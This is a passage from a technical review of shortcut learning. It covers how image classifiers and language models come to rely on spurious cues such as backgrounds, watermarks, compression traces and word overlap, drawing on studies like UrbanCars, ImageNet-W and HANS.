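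The shortcut weight stops growing at $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, the log-odds of the shortcut being right. Alavi derives the same value for the salience of a noisy cue. At this point, ordinary examples and exceptions each contribute a total signal of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. These contributions cancel for the shortcut, because it is right on ordinary examples and wrong on exceptions, but they add up for the core feature, which is right on both.

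LaBonte and Muthukumar use this balance to estimate how long the core takes to overtake the shortcut. In an idealised model of a single neuron, with the shortcut already at its balance point and a small core weight $w_0$, the time is

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}$$

measured in units of $1/\eta$ steps. For $w_0 = 0.01$ this comes to about 18 units with 5% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%.

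The evidence for whole networks is preliminary and comes from simulations with $d = 100$. In a run with 10% exceptions, the core stayed suppressed. When the share of exceptions was large enough, the shortcut weights rose, then fell, and several neurons began to learn the core after about 500 steps. These networks eventually classified both ordinary examples and exceptions correctly but kept the shortcut, with some neurons responding mainly to it and others mainly to the core. A larger share of exceptions led to more core neurons.

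In this analysis, whether the core feature emerges depends on the share of exceptions and the length of training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* instead predicts that it depends on batch size, with small, noisy batches favouring the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations fit that prediction poorly, because the core feature could still emerge when each update averaged 5,000 new examples, which left little randomness. But the two theories assume different losses and starting networks, so a more direct test would be to train the XOR network with several batch sizes and a fixed share of exceptions.

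The game-theoretic paper also predicts that noise in the inputs can hide a weak core feature while leaving a strong shortcut nearly intact. In a large dataset, random noise of size $\sigma$ completely hides a pattern of strength $\beta$ if $\beta \le \sigma$. Above that threshold, the squared overlap between the true pattern and its noisy version is $1-\sigma^2/\beta^2$, which is 75% for a pattern twice as strong as the noise and 17% for one 1.1 times as strong. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, adding noise to the images increased shortcut bias, even though the noise contained no information about the label.

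### Several shortcuts, learned at different times

When there is more than one shortcut, a network does not necessarily learn the core from the exceptions to the first. Suppose a network has learned the first of two independent shortcuts, each with a predictivity of 95%. Most of the remaining signal comes from the 5% of examples on which the first shortcut is wrong. The second shortcut is right on 95% of those, so it is almost as useful there as the core, and if it is easier to learn, the network will probably learn it next. Both shortcuts are wrong on only 0.25% of all examples, and these are the only ones on which the core alone is right.

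Li and colleagues observed such a sequence on UrbanCars, where the task is to classify a car's body type and the shortcuts are the background and an object beside the car. After each pass through the training data (an epoch), they compared the network's answers with the labels for the car, the background and the object. They used validation images in which these labels were unrelated, so the labels for a cue that the network ignored would match its answers half the time.

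| Cue | Agreement after epoch 1 | Agreement after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 82.6% | about 71% |
| Co-occurring object | 60.6% | about 71% |
| Car body type | 55.2% | 63.4% |

(For epoch 2, the paper's text gives 71.2% for the background and 71.8% for the object, while its plot shows 71.0% and 71.2%.) The network relied mainly on the background at first, but after one more epoch it relied on both about equally. This complicates methods that infer shortcut labels from a partly trained network, because the shortcut they detect depends on how long the network has trained.

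Li and colleagues describe the change as a fall in reliance on the background, but the figures do not show whether the network's response to the background weakened. A network that followed only the background would agree with it 100% of the time, while one that weighted the three cues equally and answered with the majority would agree with each cue 75% of the time. Agreement with the background can therefore fall just because the other cues have become strong enough to override it. The response to the background may also have weakened, as the shortcut weights did in the XOR simulations. Measuring how much the score moves at each epoch when only the background is changed would separate the two explanations.

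### Are unused features missing or outvoted?

The same ambiguity affects fully trained networks. When a network misclassifies a waterbird on land, it may have failed to learn the features that identify waterbirds, or it may have learned them but given the background more weight.

One way to test whether a network has learned the core feature is to freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's features into an answer, and retrain that layer on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the frozen layers must already have contained the core feature in a usable form. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, called deep feature reweighting. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that it assumes the network has learned both core and spurious features, even if it mainly uses the spurious ones. They also credit Izmailov and colleagues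 (2022) with the idea that remedies for shortcuts depend on which features networks learn.

The XOR analysis suggests that the assumption holds when there are enough exceptions to the shortcut, because the network then contains separate core neurons that a new last layer can weight more heavily. The assumption seems to fail when the correlation is extreme, because the core weights hardly grow beyond their random starting values and leave the last layer few learned core features to use.

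Alavi reports one experiment in which last-layer retraining succeeded and one in which it failed. In both, edits to the training images made the shortcuts uninformative. The table shows accuracy on the worst flip group in each experiment.

| | Waterbirds with a watermark | Cats and dogs with four marks |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-18, trained from scratch |
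| ERM | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Only the last layer retrained on edited images | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole network retrained on edited images | 98.2% | 71.3% |

For the birds, retraining only the last layer achieved 92% of the improvement that came from retraining the whole network. The pretrained network evidently already contained good bird features, but other features outweighed them. For the cats and dogs, the figure was only 27%, and Alavi concludes that the network, which was trained from scratch, never represented the animals.

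That conclusion goes a little too far. A last layer that ignored the marks and guessed at random would be right about half the time in every group, so a score of 19.0% means the new layer still responded to the marks. When the core signal is weak, even small leftover weights on the shortcuts can determine the answer. The core feature may have been present but faint, like the weaker features in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. The score also depends on how the last layer is retrained. Deep feature reweighting, which uses group labels, reached 43.6% in the same experiment, but that is still below chance, so neither method found a usable core feature.

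Pretraining could plausibly explain the difference between the two experiments. A network pretrained to recognise objects on ImageNet has useful features before it is trained on data containing the shortcut, and further training only has to leave them intact. A network trained from scratch must learn those features while the shortcut is already reducing the training signal. However, the experiments also differ in architecture, image size, number of shortcuts and difficulty of the core task. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same images with and without it.

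### Which layers are responsible

Retraining the last layer divides the network at only one point. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, varied the division across the whole network. They split each of four image architectures into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative. They trained the blocks at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours. The shortcuts were a digit blended into the corner of small photographs, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA.

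They measured two effects, each as a share of the extra errors that the shortcut causes on clean test data. To measure core feature forgetting, they trained the early blocks on shortcut data and the later ones on clean data. Any extra errors must then occur because the early blocks no longer supply core information in usable form. To measure spurious feature encoding, they trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on shortcut data. The drop in errors, compared with training every block on shortcut data, measures how much the early blocks had contributed by making the shortcut easy to use.

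In networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on data with a very common shortcut, the last layer accounted for 66.9% to 87.9% of the forgetting, meaning that training just that layer on clean data would have removed that share of the extra errors. A ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. The last layer accounted for 67.0% of the increase, so correcting it alone would bring the error rate down to roughly 7%. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for the last layer's share, because the earlier layers still supplied the core feature and the last layer gave it too little weight. The remaining third of the increase on Waterbirds came from a real loss of usable information in the earlier layers.

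These results support Alavi's finding for the pretrained bird network, but they also show that even pretrained networks usually lose some of the core feature. More of the forgetting happened in earlier layers when the shortcut had more exceptions. In a small vision transformer trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the last layer's share of the forgetting fell from 80.6% to 63.7% when 15 in 16 training images were edited to match the shortcut, rather than 127 in 128.

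Encoding happened earlier in the network, and its location depended on the shortcut. In the same transformer, two early blocks did about 80% of the encoding for the corner digit. For gender in CelebA, the fifth of the six blocks contributed 59% to 65% in all four architectures. This makes sense if early layers detect simple local patterns and later ones detect more abstract properties. The first layer also contributed to encoding in networks trained from scratch, but it contributed little in fine-tuned ones.

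The contributions of individual blocks did not add up to the whole effect. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained one block on the corner-digit data and the other five on clean data, at most 10% of the extra errors appeared, because the other blocks could compensate for the one that had learned from the shortcut. Yet when they trained a single middle block on clean data and the other five on the corner-digit data, up to 76% of the extra errors disappeared. The effect of correcting one block therefore depends on what the blocks around it have learned.

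## What several shortcuts cost image classifiers

Ordinary test sets contain few images in which several shortcuts all mislead the classifier. But researchers who build datasets with planted cues can make as many of these images as they need and vary each cue separately.

### Two planted shortcuts in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built each UrbanCars image from a car in the centre, a background scene and an object to the right of the car. Sedans and hatchbacks count as urban cars, and trucks and vans count as country cars. City scenes include alleys and crosswalks, while country scenes include forest and field roads. City objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, while country objects include cows and horses. In the training set, the scene and the object each match the car's category 95% of the time, independently of each other. In the test set, each matches half the time, so all combinations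 are equally common.

A ResNet-50 trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, calculated by weighting the accuracy on each test group by that group's share of the training set. The researchers then measured how far accuracy fell below that figure when one or both cues pointed to the wrong class.

| Misleading cue | Drop in accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
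|---|---|---|
| Background only | 15.3 points | 82.3% |
| Object only | 11.2 points | 86.4% |
| Both | 69.2 points | 28.4% |

The joint drop is 2.6 times the sum of the single drops, and an accuracy of 28.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet these errors lower in-distribution accuracy by less than 0.2 points, because such pictures are rare in the training distribution.

These results appeared at a conference in 2023. Alavi later rebuilt the dataset with the original code and trained a ResNet-50 on it three times. In-distribution accuracy was 98.5%. It fell by 8.3 points when the background was misleading, 10.1 when the object was, and 61.4 when both were. The single drops were smaller than in the original study, but the joint drop was again several times their sum. With both cues misleading, accuracy averaged 37.1% but was only 20.0% for the worse of the two classes, so it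 must have been about 54% for the other.

The two studies differ on which cue has the larger effect on its own. In Alavi's networks the object caused the larger drop, but swapping the background changed more answers (22.9%, compared with 18.0% for the object) and moved the score slightly further. The two cues are so similar in strength that their order depends on the measure used.

### Why small losses combine into a large one

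If each misleading cue lowers the margin by a fixed amount, as in the additive rule, the reductions in margin should add up even though the losses in accuracy do not. The published accuracies allow a rough check. Suppose that margins within each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy when neither cue misleads, $A_1$ and $A_2$ the accuracies when one does, and $A_{12}$ the accuracy when both do. Then

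$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{12}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_1) + \Phi^{-1}(A_2) - \Phi^{-1}(A_0)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the average margin that would produce it, measured in units of the spread. For UrbanCars, $A_0$ follows from the in-distribution accuracy and the three drops. It is 99.2% in the original study and 99.6% in the later one.

The table also includes Alavi's version of Waterbirds, which adds a watermark. The network classified 99.6% of pictures correctly when neither cue was misleading, 91.9% when the background was misleading and 97.3% when the watermark was misleading.

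| Dataset and study | Both mislead: estimate from adding accuracy losses | Both mislead: estimate from adding margins | Both mislead: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, Li and colleagues | 70% | 35% | 28.4% |
| UrbanCars, Alavi | 79% | 42% | 37.1% |
| Waterbirds with a watermark, Alavi | 90% | 75% | 66.5% |

Adding margins gives much better estimates than adding losses, although all three are still 5 to 9 points too high. The remaining error need not mean that the cues interact, because a tiny change in $A_0$ changes the estimate a lot when $A_0$ is close to 100%. For the birds, raising $A_0$ from 99.6% to 99.8% would lower the estimate from 75% to 67%, almost exactly the measured value.

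The bird experiment also shows that predictivity does not fully determine a cue's weight. The background was right 95% of the time in training and the watermark 90%, so under the log-odds rule the background should have 1.3 times the watermark's salience. The measured saliences were 4.4 and 2.6, a ratio of 1.7. The background's larger size may explain the difference, as size did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The network still used the birds. When Alavi pasted in a bird of the other class and kept the same kind of background, 58.8% of the answers followed the new bird.

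### Four and eight shortcuts

With more shortcuts, a network can ignore the core feature altogether. Alavi's network for telling cats from dogs, for example, scored 0.0% when all four artificial marks (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes) pointed to the wrong species. When the animal was swapped for one of the other species and the marks stayed the same, the network never changed its answer to match the new animal.

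Average accuracy over the 16 flip groups was 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from a network that ignores the animal and classifies by a weighted vote of the four marks. Reversing all four marks reverses the vote, whatever the weights, so for every group such a network gets right, there is another it gets wrong.

Alavi also used these images to test additivity more directly, measuring how much each mark changed the score for each picture and adding these effects to predict accuracy when several marks misled at once. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variance in the measured accuracies. Using one average effect per mark still explained 97.1%. Both figures cover a mix of networks trained by ERM and networks for which some marks had been made uninformative during training. Their accuracies range from near 0% to near 100%, which makes it easier to explain a high share of the variance than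 it would be for ERM networks alone.

A version with eight marks added a second corner patch, a central dot, a stripe and a small checkerboard, which together covered 7.2% of the picture. ERM accuracy was 99.9% in distribution and 0.0% when all eight marks were misleading. But randomising any single mark changed at most 1.3% of the answers, because the other seven outweighed it. Testing one cue at a time can therefore miss a joint failure in deep networks, as it can in the linear model.

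Misleading marks began to lower accuracy when there were more of them. Accuracy averaged 89.7% over the 15 combinations in which at least one of the four new marks misled and the original four did not. In one of these combinations, all four new marks misled, and accuracy was 17.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.4 points between training runs. Networks trained on the same kind of data can therefore differ a great deal in how much they rely on each mark.

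### A watermark shortcut in ImageNet

Li and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted in ImageNet, the most widely used image benchmark. Many training pictures in its "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. When a ResNet-50 recognised cartons, maps of the regions that most influenced it centred on the watermark. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall.

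To test for the shortcut, the researchers created ImageNet-W by laying a semi-transparent watermark over every validation picture. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. Networks responded to it even though its text differed from that of the training watermarks, so the presence of a watermark seems to matter more than its wording.

The watermark lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across 19 models of various designs, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. On carton pictures, however, the watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points, to 88%.

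The overall drop in accuracy overstates the effect of the shortcut, because a watermark across the centre also covers part of the object. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" across all pictures rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from mistakes other than choosing "carton". The improvement on carton pictures is better evidence of the shortcut, since covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so each picture counts for two percentage points.

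The same network's accuracy also fell by about 69 points when the researchers replaced textures through style transfer, and by about 5 points when they replaced backgrounds with those of other classes. A network trained on ordinary photographs can therefore be sensitive to several incidental cues at once, even if nobody planted them. The sizes of these drops can't be used to rank the three shortcuts, because style transfer destroys far more of a picture than its texture.

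### Larger and newer models

Larger models and models trained on more data usually lost less accuracy on ImageNet-W, but all of them lost some. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and classifies a picture by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. Three versions of CLIP lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points of accuracy overall, while their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a collection of captioned web images used to train some of these versions. Collecting more web data can therefore add more examples of the same shortcut.

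Pretraining on more images did not reduce reliance on every shortcut. A network pretrained on a billion images lost 6.5 points from the watermark, while the same architecture trained only on ImageNet lost 14.2. The pretrained network lost slightly more from changed backgrounds, 7.1 points compared with 6.4. In another network, pretraining on 3.6 billion images greatly improved recognition of drawings and other artistic versions of objects but almost doubled the loss from changed backgrounds, from 5.4 to 10.4 points. Only the last layer of that network was trained on ImageNet, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

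Alavi (2026) tested six pretrained networks on images of birds with a watermark. After ERM training, accuracy when both cues were misleading ranged from 54.7% for a ResNet-18 to 85.4% for a large CLIP model. Accuracy depended more on model size than on whether pretraining used captions. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on labelled images scored 81.9%, and a CLIP model with the same architecture scored 81.4%. However, the transformers were trained with a different algorithm from the ResNets, so size alone may not explain the difference between those families.

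CLIP can also classify the birds without training on this dataset. When it does, its answers depend heavily on the wording of the class descriptions. The table gives its accuracy on the worst flip group.

| Wording | Medium CLIP model | Large CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 73.6% | 83.5% |
| Plain class names | 46.3% | 74.3% |
| Habitats | 32.8% | 34.5% |

The low scores in the last row are unsurprising, because descriptions of habitats direct the model to the background. But even the plain class names contain the words "water" and "land", which may be why they do worse than species names. How much a model of this kind relies on a shortcut depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the training data.

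### When a second shortcut costs little

The joint failures in UrbanCars contrast with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They gave each class its own watermark word, such as "Copyright", "License" or "Private". The watermarks varied in size, position and colour, but the word always identified the class.

They trained networks on five versions of the data:

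- the objects alone
- objects with their backgrounds
- objects with watermarks
- objects with both
- objects with backgrounds and two watermarks, one of them a web address

Zhao and colleagues then tested each network on pictures with random backgrounds, with watermarks from other classes, and with both. The network trained on objects alone did best overall, followed by the one trained with watermarks, and the one trained with backgrounds did worst. The networks trained with both cues usually scored between those trained with only one. They concluded that the background was a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one.

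"Between" here refers to a comparison of networks trained on different data, whereas the UrbanCars drops compare a single network's results on different test pictures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a second shortcut in the training data can somewhat reduce a network's reliance on the first. The second shortcut can still make the network do worse on pictures where both are misleading.

A further experiment in the same paper permits a closer comparison. A large vision transformer, trained on pictures with both backgrounds and watermarks, scored 98.0% on ordinary validation pictures. It scored 77.1% with random backgrounds, 73.6% with random watermarks and 74.2% with both. Adding a wrong watermark to a picture with a random background therefore cost only 2.9 points. In UrbanCars, adding a misleading object to a picture with a misleading background cost 54. (The lowest of the three scores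 belongs to random watermarks alone, which fits badly with the conclusion that watermarks were the weak shortcut.)

The number of classes probably explains part of this contrast. UrbanCars has only two classes, so two misleading cues always point to the same wrong one, whereas with nine classes they usually point to different ones. For example, if the core adds 3 points to the correct class and a misleading background and watermark each add 2 points to a wrong class, the wrong class wins by 4 to 3 when both cues point to it. When they point to different wrong classes, the correct class wins with 3 points against 2 and 2. If the background is drawn at random from all nine classes and the watermark from the eight wrong ones, both point to the same wrong class in only about one picture in nine.

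The watermarks were also harder to use than the one in ImageNet-W, where a network could associate the mere presence of writing with cartons. In ImageNet-9 every class had writing on it, so the network had to tell apart nine words that varied in size, colour and position. A cue can therefore be perfectly predictive but have low availability. Pretraining on a large version of ImageNet may also have helped by giving the network good features for the objects themselves.

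Zhao and colleagues offer another possibility, that networks learn the relation between background and watermark as a third cue, which a purely additive model cannot represent. Testing this would require pictures in which the two cues agree with each other but not with the object, and pictures in which the two cues disagree with each other.

### Cues that people cannot see

*Invisible Shortcuts* examines cues that, unlike backgrounds and watermarks, people can't see in a picture, such as the traces that cameras, compression and resizing leave in the pixels. These traces can predict what a picture shows because people photograph and process different subjects differently. For example, among 40 million web images with camera data, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

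To test whether such correlations make networks sensitive to the traces, the researchers recompressed ImageNet using 22 settings, which combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour. They assigned one setting to each class, then gave each picture its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. This probability determined the strength of the correlation, and they trained a ResNet-50 at each strength.

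When class and compression were uncorrelated, the compression setting could hardly be read from the network's internal activations. It became easier to read as the correlation grew. On the original test pictures, weak correlations had no noticeable effect on accuracy, but strong ones reduced it. When the test pictures had the same link between class and compression as the training pictures, stronger correlations raised accuracy. An ordinary random split of the data would therefore have made the network that relied most on the shortcut look best.

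The researchers also measured interference, because a network can carry a readable trace of compression without relying on it. They classified each test picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's representation. In one condition, only pictures of the same class shared the test picture's compression setting, and in the other, only pictures of other classes did. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both conditions. The difference in accuracy grew with the strength of the correlation in training.

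A similar experiment with camera data used three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation between topics and camera settings showed the most interference and were the worst at recognising ordinary ImageNet classes. However, the evidence on how easily the camera settings could be read from the activations was less clear in this experiment.

The planted JPEG correlation also made the networks better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, even though nobody had linked these to the classes. Networks may therefore learn a general sensitivity to fine pixel patterns that detects many traces at once. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the scene and the object are separate, and a network can rely on either alone. A general sensitivity would also make shortcuts harder to count, since cues with different names in a camera's records may be nearly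 the same cue to the network.

The natural correlations are much weaker than most of the planted ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, which fits the hypothesis, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. This sensitivity partly explains why some of these networks are good at detecting AI-generated images.

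### Looking for several shortcuts in one dataset

In real datasets, nobody has a list of the cues. A shortcut may affect only some of the images, so an average over the whole dataset can hide it. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore look for patterns that recur within parts of a dataset.

Their method compares three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second is trained on the same task, using data in which a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, is roughly balanced across the labels. The third is trained to predict the attribute. For each picture, an attribution method estimates how much each region of a grid contributed to each network's answer, and the researchers rank the regions by these estimates. The lists of ranks are $u$ for the audited network, $w$ for the one trained on balanced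 data and $v$ for the one that predicts the attribute.

They then remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit to $w$ can explain, and correlate the remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w})$$

A high value means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasise similar regions to a degree that the task alone does not explain. The correlation is a sum of contributions from individual regions, so it also yields a map of where the two networks agree. An equivalent calculation gives a map for the task. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pictures into "shortcut groups" with similar pairs of maps. These groups depend on which regions the network uses as evidence, while flip groups depend on which cues are misleading.

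Achara and colleagues applied this to chest X-rays, tissue slides, skin lesions, CelebA and Waterbirds. A single dataset contained several distinct patterns, and the groups differed in their error rates and in their mix of people or image types. The groups with the highest estimated risk contained a large share of a network's errors. Covering the regions linked to the task reduced accuracy considerably, which supports the interpretation of the task maps.

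Two shortcut groups may reflect the same shortcut, since one cue can appear in different places in different pictures. The method also needs labels for the attribute it investigates, so it can locate a suspected shortcut but cannot discover an unlabeled attribute. Compression traces would be particularly hard to locate because they are spread over the whole picture, so a map would show no distinctive region.

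## What several shortcuts cost language models

Text datasets tend to contain many shortcuts already, whereas image researchers usually have to add a second one to their data. Each sentence has a length, a style and particular words, and any of these can predict a label. The best-studied example is natural language inference, where the task is to label the relationship between one sentence (the premise) and another (the hypothesis) as entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the research uses two datasets, SNLI and its more varied successor MNLI.

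### Several cues in one dataset

For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this procedure left clues to the labels. A simple text classifier they trained on the hypotheses alone correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%.

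Workers often wrote a contradiction by negating something, a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose or a cause, and an entailment by making the premise vaguer. Some of the resulting cues are very reliable but rare. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs in SNLI's training data. Over 99% of the pairs containing the word are therefore contradictions, but they make up less than half a percent of all pairs, so a classifier needs many such cues to reach 67% accuracy. Length is a weaker cue that applies to every pair. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

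A model needs both the premise and the hypothesis to use word overlap as a cue. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Two cues can agree, as in the SNLI example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The word "not" suggests contradiction, and words missing from the premise, such as "money", count against entailment, so both cues are consistent with the correct label, contradiction. The cues conflict when the premise is "The doctor saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The doctor did not see the lawyer". The high word overlap suggests entailment, while "not" suggests contradiction, which is again correct.

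With three labels, two misleading cues can also point to different wrong answers. "The doctor near the actor did not dance" leaves open whether "The actor did not dance" is true, so the correct label is neutral. But word overlap suggests entailment, and "not" suggests contradiction. As in ImageNet-9, joint failures may therefore be less severe than with two classes.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models depended on the hypothesis cues by dividing the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MNLI test sets, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Both hard scores are well above chance, so the model also used the premise. The drop probably overstates its reliance on the cues, since some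 hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons.

### The HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested overlap directly. Its dataset, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and in each pair every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the hypotheses follow from their premises and half do not. A model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will therefore get only the first half right.

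HANS covers three versions of the cue:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

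McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which had already trained on a large body of general text, on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. The table shows its accuracy on HANS and the number of MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each version of the cue. (The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence pairs, which include the constituent pairs.)

| Cue | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Accuracy, entailment | Accuracy, non-entailment |
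|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test in 2026 with BERT trained by plain empirical risk minimization. It scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of non-entailment, where guessing would give 50%.

People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors followed a different pattern from BERT's. Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments. BERT could also learn to tell the two apart. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to its training data, equal to only about 8% of the original set, it scored 100% on every part of HANS. But when they added no entailments with passive premises, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because the added passive sentences were all non-entailments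 and had become a new cue for non-entailment.

The cue's predictivity in MNLI is between 89% and 95%, similar to that of the planted shortcuts in image benchmarks, but complete overlap occurs in fewer than 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. BERT probably learned a graded version of the rule, in which more overlap makes entailment more likely, since that version would apply to many more pairs.

A model may keep using overlap despite the few exceptions. Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that a negation in only the premise means contradiction. As in the example with two independent image shortcuts, the model can learn a second shortcut from the exceptions to the first instead of learning the core feature.

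### Why pretrained models depend on rare exceptions

BERT's failure on HANS is avoidable. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI for 20 epochs. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS overall, about the score from always answering "entailment". The standard pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and a large version of RoBERTa, pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT, scored 77.1%.

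Tu and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps these models avoid the shortcut by helping them generalise from the exceptions in their fine-tuning data, rather than by teaching them a general understanding of sentences. By their count, MNLI contains 727 pairs in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. They removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had almost no effect.

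At 6.4%, they had removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 complete exceptions, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap must have helped too. The largest RoBERTa model lost somewhat less accuracy than the others, but it also depended on the exceptions.

The models learned from the exceptions slowly. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs significantly improved its HANS results. This fits the theory that a shortcut reduces the training signal from ordinary examples but not from exceptions. Stopping when ordinary test accuracy levels off, which is common practice, can therefore preserve a shortcut that further training would weaken.

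Models need more exceptions when the core task is harder. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to recognise whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Here the shortcut is that questions made of the same words are usually paraphrases, and the training set contains 247 exceptions. The test pairs included "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretraining hardly helped, and every model scored below 43%. Even when they trained models directly on almost 12,000 such pairs, accuracy reached only about 90%, whereas on HANS it quickly reached 100%.

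### Which shortcut wins in question answering

These studies do not show which shortcut a language model would rely on if several worked equally well. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested this in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* They used the same approach that Scimeca and colleagues used for colour, size and shape. They trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that every shortcut under study could answer, then tested the models on questions where only one worked.

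In extractive question answering, a model has to mark the answer in a passage. The researchers examined three shortcuts for this task:

- **Position:** look for the answer in the first sentence.
- **Word matching:** look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- **Type matching:** choose the only name, date or other entity of the kind the question asks for.

On both datasets tested, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, models scored highest when only the position shortcut worked. Most of that advantage appeared in the first few hundred training steps. But the models also scored higher when only word matching or only type matching worked than when none of the three shortcuts did, so they had learned a mixture of them.

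In multiple-choice questions, the two candidate shortcuts were a word correlated with correct options ("and" in the RACE dataset and "a" in ReClor) and the word overlap between an option and the rest of the text. Overlap had the larger effect early in training, but the correlated word had the larger effect by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can already compare words across a text but need hundreds of steps to discover that "and" is a useful cue in a particular dataset. The cue that is easiest to extract from a pretrained model therefore doesn't always dominate after training.

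To measure how easily models learned each shortcut, the researchers used description length, which Marty and colleagues later used to explain preferences in vision. They built training sets in which only one shortcut worked, divided each into successive portions $B_1, \dots, B_S$, and calculated

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{S}\;\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{k-1}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{k-1}$ is a model trained from the same starting point on all the portions before $B_k$, and it predicts the answers in $B_k$. For the first portion, all answers count as equally likely. $L$ is the total number of bits needed to correct the predictions across all portions. A shortcut that models learn from few examples gives a short description.

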